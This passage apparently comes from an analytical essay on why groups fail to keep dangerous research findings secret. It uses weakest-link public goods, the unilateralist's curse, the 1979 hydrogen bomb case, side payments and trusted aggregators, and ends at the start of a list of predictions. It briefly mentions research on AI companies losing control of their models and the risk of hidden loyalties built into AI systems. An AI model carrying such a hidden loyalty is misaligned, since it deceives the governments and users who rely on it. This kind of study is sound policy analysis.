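The expression in square brackets is what a holder gains by waiting slightly longer. The extra time is worth $h$ only if all the others are still silent, but it costs $p$ in any case. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

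$$\mu\,[f(1) - f(0)] = \frac{h}{n} - p$$

Holders choose the full delay more often than immediate publication only if $h > np$, however noisy their decisions are. In laboratory experiments, Goeree and Holt found that people reduced their effort when it became more expensive, even though the equilibria were the same.

The mistakes matter because holders anticipate them. Suppose that holders can only publish or withhold, that $p = 1$ and $h = 5$, and that there is enough noise for a holder who would gain 1 by publishing to do so only 73% of the time. If each of the others stays silent with probability $\sigma$, a holder's own probability of silence is

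$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h\sigma^{n-1} - p)/\mu}}$$

with $\mu = 1$. Two holders each stay silent about 98% of the time, and the secret survives with probability 0.96. Five holders can still manage 97% each, which gives the secret a 0.84 chance, although they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where most of them publish. With six, the quiet equilibrium disappears. Each holder's small chance of a mistake makes the others more likely to publish, which in turn weakens the first holder's reason for silence, until each of them publishes about 73% of the time.

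The group size at which this happens depends heavily on the noise. If $\mu$ is 0.5 instead of 1, a hundred holders can still keep withholding, though they can also still end up publishing. The model is therefore better evidence that large groups are fragile than that any particular group size is the limit.

### New holders

A secret can also end because somebody outside the group finds it. Suppose that $r$ parties a year rediscover the finding independently and at random times, and that a fraction $f$ of them publish it straight away. Publications then arrive at an average rate of $rf$ a year, so the expected length of the secret is

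$$\frac{1}{rf} \text{ years}$$

and the chance that it lasts $T$ years is $e^{-rfT}$. If somebody rediscovers a method every two years on average and one in five of them publishes, the secret lasts ten years on average. If AI tools make discovery ten times faster, it lasts one year. The original holders can't prevent this by being more careful.

People who rediscover the finding and keep quiet add to the number of holders. If five teams start with a secret, two more parties find it each year and a tenth of the newcomers publish, a secret that survives five years will have about 14 holders. With $p/h = 0.2$, the trust each holder needs in every other rises from 0.67 to 0.88 over that time. That trust may be hard to establish because the original five may not know who the newcomers are.

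Software flaws give a rough idea of $r$ before AI. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites data from the research organisation RAND in which a second party had found the same flaw in under 1% of cases after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years. A constant rate of about 0.037 rediscoveries a year, or one every 27 years, fits both figures.

At that rate, defenders usually have time to repair a flaw before somebody else finds it. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers, gives them 120 days to issue a repair. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If $r = 0.037$, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 120 days is about 1.2%. If AI raised $r$ a hundredfold, the chance would be about 70%.

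Faster repairs would offset some of this. In the same survey, Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws reported as found by an AI system. Even at the hundredfold rate, the chance of rediscovery within three weeks is about 19%.

How much AI has raised $r$ is less clear. People are certainly finding more flaws. The number publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). But this doesn't show that different people are finding the same flaws.

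Linux maintainers have received many duplicate reports of flaws. In May 2026 Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (TechRadar, *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*). He concluded that most flaws found with AI are not really secret. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, said in August that very similar reports often arrive almost simultaneously (Samuel, 2026, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*). He suspects that public AI services pass one user's discovery on to others who ask similar questions. If so, a researcher could leak a finding just by discussing it with a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that the same model tends to find the same flaws in the same code.

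Different models find the same flaws much less often. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the security company Echo had three leading models search three software projects. Of the 121 possible flaws they found, one turned up in all three models' results, 20 in two, and 100 in just one. At least two models therefore found 17% of the flaws in a single exercise. That share isn't comparable with RAND's yearly figures, because Echo had all the models search the same code. The test does suggest that rediscovery depends on how many people are using the same model on the same problem, as well as on how capable the models are.

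### The contrast with ordinary public goods

Large groups also have trouble providing goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing the best amount of a collective good. This is because each member gets only a small share of the benefit from their own contribution, and a larger group costs more to organise.

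But when a village is building a sea wall, a newcomer who carries even one stone makes it higher. A new holder cannot add to a secret in this way, because including another number can never raise the minimum:

$$\min(x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}) \le \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Group size affects additive and weakest-link goods differently even when players' decisions are noisy. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) models additive goods and finds that total contributions rise with the number of participants. In Anderson, Goeree and Holt's later model of weakest-link goods, each player contributes less as the group grows.

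Olson's mechanism can also apply to secrets if the holders divide a fixed amount of harm among themselves. Suppose a disclosure would lead to an industry-wide fine of 20 units, split equally, and each holder would gain 1 unit by publishing. Silence is stable for up to 20 holders. With 21, each holder's share of the fine is less than what it would gain by publishing.

Olson also recognised that one member of a group may value a good so highly that they will provide it alone. A rich villager, for example, can pay for a village's whole sea wall while the neighbours do nothing. But someone who holds a dangerous research result cannot keep it secret alone, even if they would lose everything from its disclosure, because any other holder can still publish it.

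## Disagreement over whether a finding is dangerous

In the cases so far, the holders agreed about how much harm a disclosure would do. In practice, holders have to estimate this harm, and their estimates differ. Suppose the five AI teams with the hospital attack method want no credit and care only about the public. Each will publish if and only if it thinks publication does more good than harm. They may still release a finding they should have withheld, because any team that overestimates the net benefit of publishing can act alone.

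Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model this problem. Publication has a true value $V$, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of $N$ holders sees $V$ plus a random error, and publishes if the result is above zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a harmful finding gets out with probability

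$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

Here $F(-V)$ is the chance that one holder's error is too small to make the finding look worth publishing.

Let $V = -1$, and let each team's error follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single team mistakes the loss for a gain and publishes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one team publishes is 58% with five teams and 97% with twenty. This happens even though no team is biased, because the largest of five errors averages about 1.16, which is enough to make a loss of 1 look like a small gain. If the five teams voted, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time, because at least three teams would have to make the same mistake.

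The curse matters most when the harm is about as large as the typical error. At $V = -0.1$, at least one of the five teams publishes 95% of the time, but the finding does little harm. At $V = -3$, the probability that any team publishes is below 1%. That low probability is reassuring only if teams can judge very harmful findings as accurately as mildly harmful ones. If the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the probability rises back to 58%. Estimates for a method that nobody has yet misused may well be that rough.

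The calculation also assumes that the teams make independent errors. If all five adopt the same outside expert's estimate, they are right or wrong together. The chance of publication then falls to 0.16, but voting no longer helps.

Making the teams liable for the harm, which might stop them from free-riding, would do nothing here. They already count all of it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Bostrom and colleagues' main historical example is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, every government that had the bomb kept the design secret. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a degree in economics, then worked out an account of it from public sources and conversations with scientists. He believed that secrecy kept citizens from having a say over nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, planned to print his article, and in March 1979 the US government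 went to court to stop publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, experts gave written evidence both for and against letting the magazine publish its article. The judge, Warren (1979), concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions". Even the Federation of American Scientists opposed publication, as Aftergood (2002) recalled in its newsletter. Warren granted an injunction because he thought that wrongly allowing the article might help bring about a nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would damage press freedom in a way that people could later repair.

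The injunction against *The Progressive* was not enough to keep the secret. According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*, a newspaper printed a different account of the bomb, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published Morland's article that November.

Two of the experts, Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder, tried to settle their disagreement in private letters. Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, had given evidence for the government, and Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, supported the magazine. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) reproduces their ten letters. They agreed on what each of several published articles contained, but not on what a foreign government would learn from them. Kidder thought that any country able to build an atomic bomb could assemble competent scientists, who would find the articles and deduce the secret.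 Bethe doubted it, pointing out that the French had taken about ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. He worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists were competent but might not think of the main idea unaided.

In his last note, Bethe conceded two points about the published material but still disagreed about the French. He had written in May that they might have found some middle ground if not for the lawsuit. Secrecy also slowed them down, because Bethe's university could not handle classified mail and he had to read some of the papers during visits to government sites.

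It is unclear whether publishing Morland's article was a mistake, and the net value of doing so may have been close to zero. Wellerstein notes that no new country, except possibly Israel, developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War. Materials, experience and industry were bigger obstacles than information. The article doesn't seem to have done much good either. Many of Morland's allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought publishing it was rash, and a former arms control official argued that it had increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for disarmament.

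The case also departs from the model because the governments had military reasons for secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence that they thought publication would be bad for the world. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge the outcome. They offer a clearer example from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

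### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the unilateralist's curse, and suggest several ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often.

Holders can first share their evidence and reasoning. This may fail, as it largely did with Bethe and Kidder, and it is risky when the evidence is itself the dangerous finding. A holder can also lower its estimate of the value of publishing to allow for the unilateralist's curse, or follow a rule about who decides, whatever it privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues describe following such a rule as "comply in action, defy in thought".

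Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the team with the tallest director decide, cuts the five teams' chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%. A majority vote works better, and teams can also defer to existing laws or customs. If they cannot communicate, each team can imagine a vote and publish only if it expects most of the others to vote in favour. This works less well if optimistic teams assume that everyone shares their view.

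A vote among the teams that hold the finding may still be skewed, because teams that thought the research too dangerous to do have no finding and so get no vote. Adding outsiders could correct this, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that outsiders would have to learn the secret to judge it. A trusted body that pools judgements in confidence might reduce this problem. A team might also vote while planning to publish whatever the result, which would let it influence the others' decisions without being bound by the vote itself.

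A more general objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The 2013 version also cites Galileo, who should perhaps have obeyed the Church under a principle of deferring to others.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that in Ellsberg's case the imagined vote could include the public. They also suggest that unilateral action may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. If so, the principle would do harm wherever that deference survives. It could also help powerful groups hide things the public ought to know. The tobacco companies would have kept their research secret longer if Liggett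 had deferred to the majority.

### What the others' silence implies

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse depends on holders naively acting on their own impressions. It applies Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 result about juries. A holder's decision matters only if all the others stay silent, because otherwise the finding gets out anyway. A rational holder should therefore decide as if everyone else had stayed silent, and consider what their silence would imply.

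Suppose a finding is equally likely to be good or bad to publish, and each of five teams has a 75% chance of forming the correct impression. A team with a favourable impression would be 75% confident that publication is good if it considered only that impression. But if the other four teams would have published on a favourable impression, their silence means that all four had unfavourable ones. The odds that publication is good are then 1 to 27, so the team should stay silent.

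If every team reasons this way, though, they all stay silent whatever they think. Their silence then carries no information, and a team with a favourable impression should trust it again. The argument settles down only when each such team publishes with some probability $w$ that leaves it indifferent. If the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, this requires

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25}\left(\frac{1 - 0.75w}{1 - 0.25w}\right)^{4} = 1$$

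The left side gives the odds that publication is good, given one favourable impression and four silent teams. The solution is $w \approx 0.43$.

A harmful finding then gets out 43% of the time, compared with 76% if every team follows its own impression. As the number of teams grows, the figure levels off at around 42% instead of approaching 100%. So this reasoning removes much of the curse but leaves a large risk. It also leads the five teams to hide a useful finding 14% of the time, which they would almost never do if they followed their impressions. A majority vote would get either kind of finding wrong only about 10% of the time.

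The teams can reduce the danger further by demanding more confidence. If they need to be at least 70% sure before publishing, a harmful finding gets out only 14% of the time, but a useful one stays hidden 63% of the time.

The reply depends on strong assumptions. The holders must start from the same beliefs, care equally about the public, and have independent and equally accurate impressions. Each must also know roughly how many others there are and expect them to reason in the same way. Holders who want credit for publishing, or whose silence protects a trade secret, do not meet these assumptions. Silence from a team that has not yet noticed the danger, or has not finished writing its paper, is not evidence about whether publication would be harmful.

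Bostrom and colleagues had already described this kind of reasoning, but doubted that people could usually manage it. The evidence is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment in which individual jurors responded to the logic of unanimous verdicts, although theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. It also cites a study of American federal auctions, where firms seemed to avoid the similar mistake of bidding too much whenever they overestimated the value of what was for sale. Those firms had money at stake and practice at bidding, whereas a research team may face a decision about a dangerous finding only once.

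### When one pessimist can block publication

The curse is reversed if publication needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic holder of the finding then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Co-authors can have the same veto, as can five teams that each hold one essential step of a method.

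Returning to the example with normal errors, suppose that a finding might be worth either $-1$ or $+1$ to the public. Five holders could decide in several ways:

| Rule | Harmful finding gets out | Useful finding stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| Each publishes only if its estimate exceeds 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| One holder, chosen in advance, decides | 0.16 | 0.16 |
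| Majority vote | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The group averages its estimates | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All five must agree to publish | 0.0001 | 0.58 |

The threshold in the second row is the best one for five holders who cannot communicate, if the values of findings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bostrom and colleagues give thresholds of 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. Holders who adopt a threshold suited to their number greatly reduce the danger, and they can do so without knowing who the others are if they can guess how many there are.

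Requiring every holder of a finding to agree before it is published is attractive when disclosure could be catastrophic and secrecy would do little harm. But if a useful finding would save as many lives as a harmful one would take, and the two are equally common, requiring unanimity does exactly as much damage as letting each holder decide alone to publish.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

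The sign of $V$ often depends on who would make better use of the finding. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compare what publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the method anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply the finding but could not discover it themselves, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Bethe worried about South Africa and Argentina for this reason.

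Publication helps defenders if it alerts them to a danger they didn't know about or draws more people to work on a solution. But a solution must exist, and people must be able to adopt it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a developer can usually fix one within weeks and send users the fix in an automatic update. Keeping a flaw secret also offers limited protection, since attackers may well find it themselves.

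In other fields, publishing a finding helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems one building at a time. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant share of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Their reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade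 it, and using it on phone calls might require widespread surveillance.

Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis doesn't settle whether a given paper should be published, because they deliberately count only the effects on security and leave out the research's value to medicine, the economy or science. The five teams' method is also closer to computer security than a faked voice is. Telling hospitals' software suppliers about the method may do a great deal of good if it finds flaws that hospitals can fix quickly, but publication mostly helps attackers if hospitals run old equipment that nobody can update.

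### Research transparency between rivals

Some people think that AI companies already keep far too much secret. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) defends the plan's central mechanism, which is roughly that everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results. Anyone could also run any experiment that an AI researcher can run. Trained models, customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secure.

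Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and had just helped it report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance by tying it to that risk. It could ask about dangers it had already thought of, but could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new considerations.

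Cotra argues that full transparency would let outside scientists discover dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Once they agreed that a practice was unsafe, they could check whether a company was still using it. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to point out violations. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to build a hidden loyalty to itself into an AI system that a government might later rely on.

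She concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely.

Her argument is mainly about losing control of AI systems, and it is less convincing for methods that make misuse easier. The five teams' method works on a model that people can already download, so locking up the companies' own models would not contain it. The exception for sensitive information might cover such a method, but somebody would have to decide what counts as sensitive, and the holders would disagree about that too.

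### When silence is a public good

Secrecy is worthwhile only if $H$, society's net loss from disclosure, is positive. People who want to withhold a finding need to identify someone who could use it to do harm and wouldn't soon get it anyway, and to show that this harm outweighs the benefits of publication, including help to defenders. They don't have to show that the secret would last forever. When *The Progressive*'s supporters argued that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb sooner or later, Warren answered that a delay could itself be very important.

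People who want to publish need to show that defenders can act on the finding before attackers do, or that openness brings some larger benefit. They should also explain why a warning or a summary would not be enough. Warren could find no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. Cotra, by contrast, argues that outsiders to AI research often can't tell which details matter until they have seen them.

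If the case for publication is right, $H$ is negative and withholding the finding harms the public. Having many independent holders then protects the public, because a useful finding stays hidden only if all of them wrongly judge it dangerous.

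## Side payments and trusted aggregators in theory

How long a secret lasts depends on the holder who would suffer the least harm from disclosing it relative to the reward, so the other holders may be able to prolong it by offering that holder a side payment to wait. The side payment can be money, credit or any other reward for silence.

### Raising the lowest contribution

In 1990 the economist Simon Vicary extended Hirshleifer's analysis by letting contributors give each other money. On the flood-prone island, a rich owner gains nothing by raising her own dyke above her poor neighbour's, but she may gain by giving him money, because he will spend some of it on his dyke. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote Vicary's remark that under certain circumstances such gifts "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

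Lei and colleagues model two countries that split their income between private spending $c$ and a shared good, such as disease control, whose level $G$ is the lower of their two contributions. Suppose each country's payoff is $\sqrt{cG}$, and the rich country has an income of 10 and the poor one 2. Without aid, the poor country contributes 1 and the rich one matches it, so the poor country's payoff is 1 and the rich country's is 3. If the rich country gives the poor one 2, the poor country contributes 2. The rich country matches that and has 6 left for private spending, so the payoffs rise to 2 and about 3.5. With these preferences, a rich country gains by giving money only until the poor one has a third of their combined income.

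The rich country can also give in kind by paying directly for disease control in the poor one. In this example, it would provide 2.5 units there, and both countries would be slightly better off than with a gift of money. When incomes are less unequal, the two kinds of aid can have the same results. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) had already compared them. According to Lei and colleagues, it showed that money may leave both countries better off when they are equally efficient at producing the good.

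Caparrós and Finus point out in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (working paper 2016, journal version 2020) that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link good into an additive one, because the donor can add directly to the lowest contribution. An islander, for example, could carry stones to a neighbour's dyke. Giving in kind is impossible with a secret, because nobody can stay silent on another's behalf. The closest a rich AI lab could come is to pay for better security at a poorer one. That would make an accidental leak less likely, but the poorer lab could still decide to publish.

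In these models, a poor country that receives money with no conditions spends more on disease control simply because it is richer. A research team given money on the same terms, however, still has as much to gain by publishing as before, unless the money frees it from needing a paper to win its next grant. A payment meant to prevent publication therefore has to be conditional on the team not publishing.

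### The price of ten holders' silence

Suppose ten teams have a finding. Eight would lose more from disclosure than they would gain by publishing, and they trust one another enough to stay silent. For each of the other two, the reward for publishing exceeds its own share of the harm by 2 units. A payer who can identify those two can buy silence for 4 units. Paying only one achieves nothing, because the other will still publish.

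If the payer cannot tell which teams need the money, it has to offer 2 units to every team that asks, and all ten will ask. Silence then costs 20 units, 16 of which go to the eight teams that would have kept quiet for nothing. A payer who would lose 15 units from disclosure would pay 4 for silence but not 20. For something like the hospital attack method, where the public stands to lose 1,000, even 20 is worth paying. A uniform payment must also be enough for the team that needs the most, so if one of the two teams that need money required 5 units instead of 2, the total would rise to 50.

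### Why payments can fail

Even the 4-unit deal could fall through. Under the minimum rule, as Hirshleifer put it, "each individual has a veto on the total to be provided". Suppose silence is worth 100 units to the payer. Once one of the two teams has accepted its 2 units, the other can demand nearly 100, because the payer would lose 100 if that team published. If both teams hold out for 60, their demands exceed what silence is worth and there is no deal, although 4 units would have covered what they gave up. This is the hold-out problem, which also arises when a railway company has to buy every plot along a route. The payer can't turn to a cheaper contributor, as it could with an additive good, because it needs an agreement with every team that would otherwise publish.

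Even if the payer announced a fixed price and refused to bargain, the last team could turn the offer down, knowing that the payer would be strongly tempted to raise it. The eight other teams could also bluff by threatening to publish, and a payer who does not know which teams need the money could not tell which threats are real.

Payment also gives people a reason to look for the finding. In the earlier example, somebody rediscovered a method every two years on average, one in five of them published it, and the secret lasted ten years on average. Suppose payments persuade half of those publishers to keep quiet, but the prospect of being paid triples the rate of discovery. The average falls to 6.7 years, and the fund has to deal with about three new claimants every two years. (A software company that pays a bounty for a flaw may welcome the extra searchers, since it can repair what they find.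 If nobody can repair the weakness, each new discoverer is just one more holder to pay.)

A payer could limit this by paying only teams that had the finding before the scheme began, but teams that make the finding later can publish it too.

The payer also cannot verify that a team has kept the finding secret. It can see a published paper, but not a private sale or a conversation with a colleague. If the finding appears anonymously online, any of the ten teams could be responsible.

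One answer is to pay every holder in instalments that stop as soon as anyone discloses the finding. The payer then doesn't need to know who disclosed it, and each holder has more to lose from disclosure. But the payments are worth less to a holder who doubts that the others will stay silent. One of the two teams that need money, with $p = 3$ and $h = 1$, would give up nothing by waiting if it were guaranteed 3 units for its own silence, whatever the others did. If the 3 units depended on everyone's silence, it should wait only if it were at least 75% sure that the others would stay silent. The instalments also wouldn't stop a sale that stayed private, and all ten teams would lose their remaining payments if an eleventh made the same discovery and published it.

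A payer also cannot pay holders it doesn't know about, such as that eleventh team. If there is a 30% chance that an unknown holder will publish, paying the known holders gives only a 70% chance of keeping the finding secret. Advertising for unknown holders would reveal that the finding exists and that silence about it is worth money. A standing fund for a class of findings would reveal less, but it would still encourage people to search for them.

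### When agreements hold together

Holders could also agree on a common delay and compensate the members who would rather publish sooner. In Caparrós and Finus's model, players first choose whether to join an agreement. The members then pick the contribution that maximises their joint payoff, and outsiders choose for themselves. The agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

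If the players are identical, an agreement adds nothing, because they all want the same level of provision. If they differ and cannot pay each other, no agreement that raises the level is stable, because it would have to include the least interested player and require that player to do more than it wants. If they can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level and leaves everyone better off than with no agreement.

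In the earlier case of three holders waiting for a software repair, each losing 1 unit of credit a month, an agreement among all three would set a delay of about 14 months. If one holder leaves, the other two keep an agreement between themselves, and the secret lasts for the shorter of the leaver's planned delay and the pair's.

| Value of the repair | Preferred delay (months) | Payoff from agreement, before payments | Payoff from leaving |
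|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 | 25.8 | 21.1 |
| 24 | 12 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 6 | −0.9 | 1.0 |

The least concerned holder needs about 1.9 units to stay and the middle one about 0.2. The most concerned holder would lose about 4.7 if it left, so it can pay them both and still be better off inside the agreement.

In general, the agreement holds if the keen members would lose more by leaving than the reluctant members would gain. Caparrós and Finus find that this is most likely when one member cares far more than the rest and none cares far less. In one of their examples, three players with interests of 4, 5 and 5 in the good cannot sustain an agreement even with payments. If a fourth player with an interest of 10 joins, an agreement among all four is stable. For dangerous research, this suggests that a government or large AI lab with a lot to lose could hold together an agreement that smaller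 labs could not sustain alone.

These results depend on assumptions that suit countries better than research teams. The players know each other's payoffs and divide the gains according to fixed bargaining weights, so nobody holds out for more. Leaving the agreement also gives a player no advantage in getting credit for being first. If the first to publish took all the credit, the table's payoffs for leaving would be too low, and the agreement might collapse.

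Stable agreements may also achieve little. Caparrós and Finus find that the differences between players that help make agreements stable tend to come with smaller gains from cooperation. Arce and Sandler give the example of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions. Most signatories had already cut their emissions by that much or were well on the way to doing so. Similarly, AI companies could all agree to withhold a list of findings that none of them had intended to publish.

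Arce and Sandler also show how an institution can improve on what its members would do alone by telling each of them only part of a plan. In their two-player example of a softer rule, a coordinator chooses at random between three plans and tells each holder only its own part. Both holders say nothing in one plan, and one of them reveals the idea in each of the others. Each holder's average payoff is about 3.67, compared with 3 for one holder and 1 for the other in the stable outcomes without a coordinator.

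The arrangement is fragile, though, because a holder told to say nothing expects 3.25 whether it obeys, reveals the idea or publishes everything. Even a slight extra reward for publishing would lead it to publish. Under the strict minimum rule, random plans cannot improve on universal silence, which is already the best stable outcome if $h \ge p$ for everybody. A coordinator can help under that rule only by convincing the holders that the others will stay silent.

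### What a trusted aggregator could do

A trusted aggregator is a body that collects holders' findings or judgements in confidence and coordinates what they disclose. It could do three separate jobs, which require different amounts of trust.

Pooling judgements counters the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, a majority vote cut the risk that any of the five teams would release a harmful finding from 58% to 3%, and an aggregator can collect such votes without seeing the finding. But the teams have to accept the result. If four do, and the fifth publishes whenever either the vote or its own estimate favours publication, the risk rises to 17%.

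A trusted aggregator can also assure each holder that the others will stay silent. Suppose $p/h = 0.5$, so that each of five teams will withhold if it is at least 50% sure that the other four will too. At first, each team thinks that any other team will stay silent with probability 0.7. The chance that all four others do so is $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so every team publishes. Now suppose the aggregator obtains binding promises to withhold from four of the teams and tells only those four about them. Each of the four is now 70% sure that all the others will stay silent, so it withholds. The fifth team hasn't heard about the promises and is still only 24% sure, so it publishes.

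Assurance also reveals to each team that it has competitors, which may lead the team to hurry to publish first. An aggregator that offers assurance therefore also has to protect each team's claim to priority.

The remaining job, recording priority, requires the least trust. A team can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint, instead of leaving a sealed letter with a depository. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or make a different file with the same one. The team adds random text to the file to stop people from testing guesses about its contents, then publishes the fingerprint on a dated public record. When it is safe to release the file, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he announced his law of springs as a scrambled string of letters,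 which he explained two years later.

The fingerprint proves only that the team had the file by that date, not that the result was correct or that the team hadn't stolen it. A team could also register dozens of guesses and later reveal only the right one, unless the rules limited the number of entries. An aggregator can't use fingerprints to identify teams with the same finding either, because two teams would hardly ever describe it in identical words. Assurance therefore requires a trusted reader to compare the descriptions, although recording priority does not.

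The value of deferred credit depends on how much of the reward survives the delay. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of $p$ that a silent holder eventually collects, and suppose that the finding is harmless by the time of its release. A holder who is sure of the others will wait if $\delta p \ge p - h$, or

$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{h}{p}$$

With $p = 3$ and $h = 2$, keeping a third of the credit is enough. With $p = 3$ and $h = 0.3$, the holder must keep 90% of it. A holder with $h \ge p$ needs no credit.

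Deferred credit can also reduce the harm that doubt does. If a silent holder collects $\delta p$ even when somebody else publishes first, it needs to be sure of the others only to the extent that

$$Q \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\,p}{h}$$

With $p = 1$, $h = 2$ and $\delta = 0.6$, the required confidence falls from 50% to 20%. If the credit survived in full, doubt would no longer be a reason to publish.

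Unlike cash, deferred credit needn't attract people who only want to be paid for silence, because it is worth nothing to anyone who doesn't want recognition for the work. But public credit cannot reward silence about a finding that must stay secret permanently. At best, an employer or a prize committee could inspect the record in confidence. Credit that arrives after four years may also be worth very little to a young researcher who needs a job next year.

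### What an aggregator costs

An aggregator that reads findings could also leak them. If its ten staff members learn a secret already known to five people, and each of the fifteen has a 2% chance of leaking it by accident, the chance that it stays secret falls from 0.90 to 0.74. Suppose that without an aggregator there was also a 30% chance that one of the five would publish deliberately. The aggregator would have to reduce that chance below about 14% to do more good than harm. It would also hold many secrets, so a single break-in could release them all.

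An aggregator also concentrates power. The people who run it learn about dangerous methods before almost anyone else, and can use that knowledge or favour one competitor over another. If AI companies fund the aggregator, they may use it to withhold evidence that their products are unsafe, much as tobacco companies withheld evidence that cigarettes were harmful. Outside review would reduce this risk, but the reviewers may need to know the secrets too.

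An aggregator can reveal information by showing interest in a subject. If it suddenly hires three experts on hospital networks, an outsider can guess where to look. The aggregator could disguise its interests by also accepting harmless submissions and holding every file for the same minimum period, but this would delay useful research and require more staff.

### A committee for alignment research

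*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026, proposes a modest body of this kind for AI safety research. A team that wants to withhold part of a study would convene a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it would still have to name an external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify releasing a system or making a policy, the proposal requires a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review medical research.

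The committee has to state who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether redaction or restricted access would reduce it. It then chooses one of four levels of disclosure: full publication, redaction, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release. It also sets a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Leaving out any of this is a reason to refuse the restriction. Outsiders can appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision.

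This procedure mainly guards against too much secrecy. A team that wants to publish everything never has to convene the committee, so the procedure does not restrain an optimistic holder who would end the secret by publishing. Each committee considers only one team's study, so it can pool a few people's judgements but cannot tell the team whether anyone else has the finding or intends to publish it. If someone successfully demanded a second review of a three-person committee's decision, at least two more people would learn the secret.

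The committee's public log could record priority if each signed entry also included a dated fingerprint of the withheld file. The team could then prove later what it had. The proposal already lists hash manifests, which are lists of such fingerprints, among its safeguards against gaming the rules.

### Four predictions

In terms of a holder's reward for publishing, $p$, and its own share of the harm, $h$, the theory predicts that:

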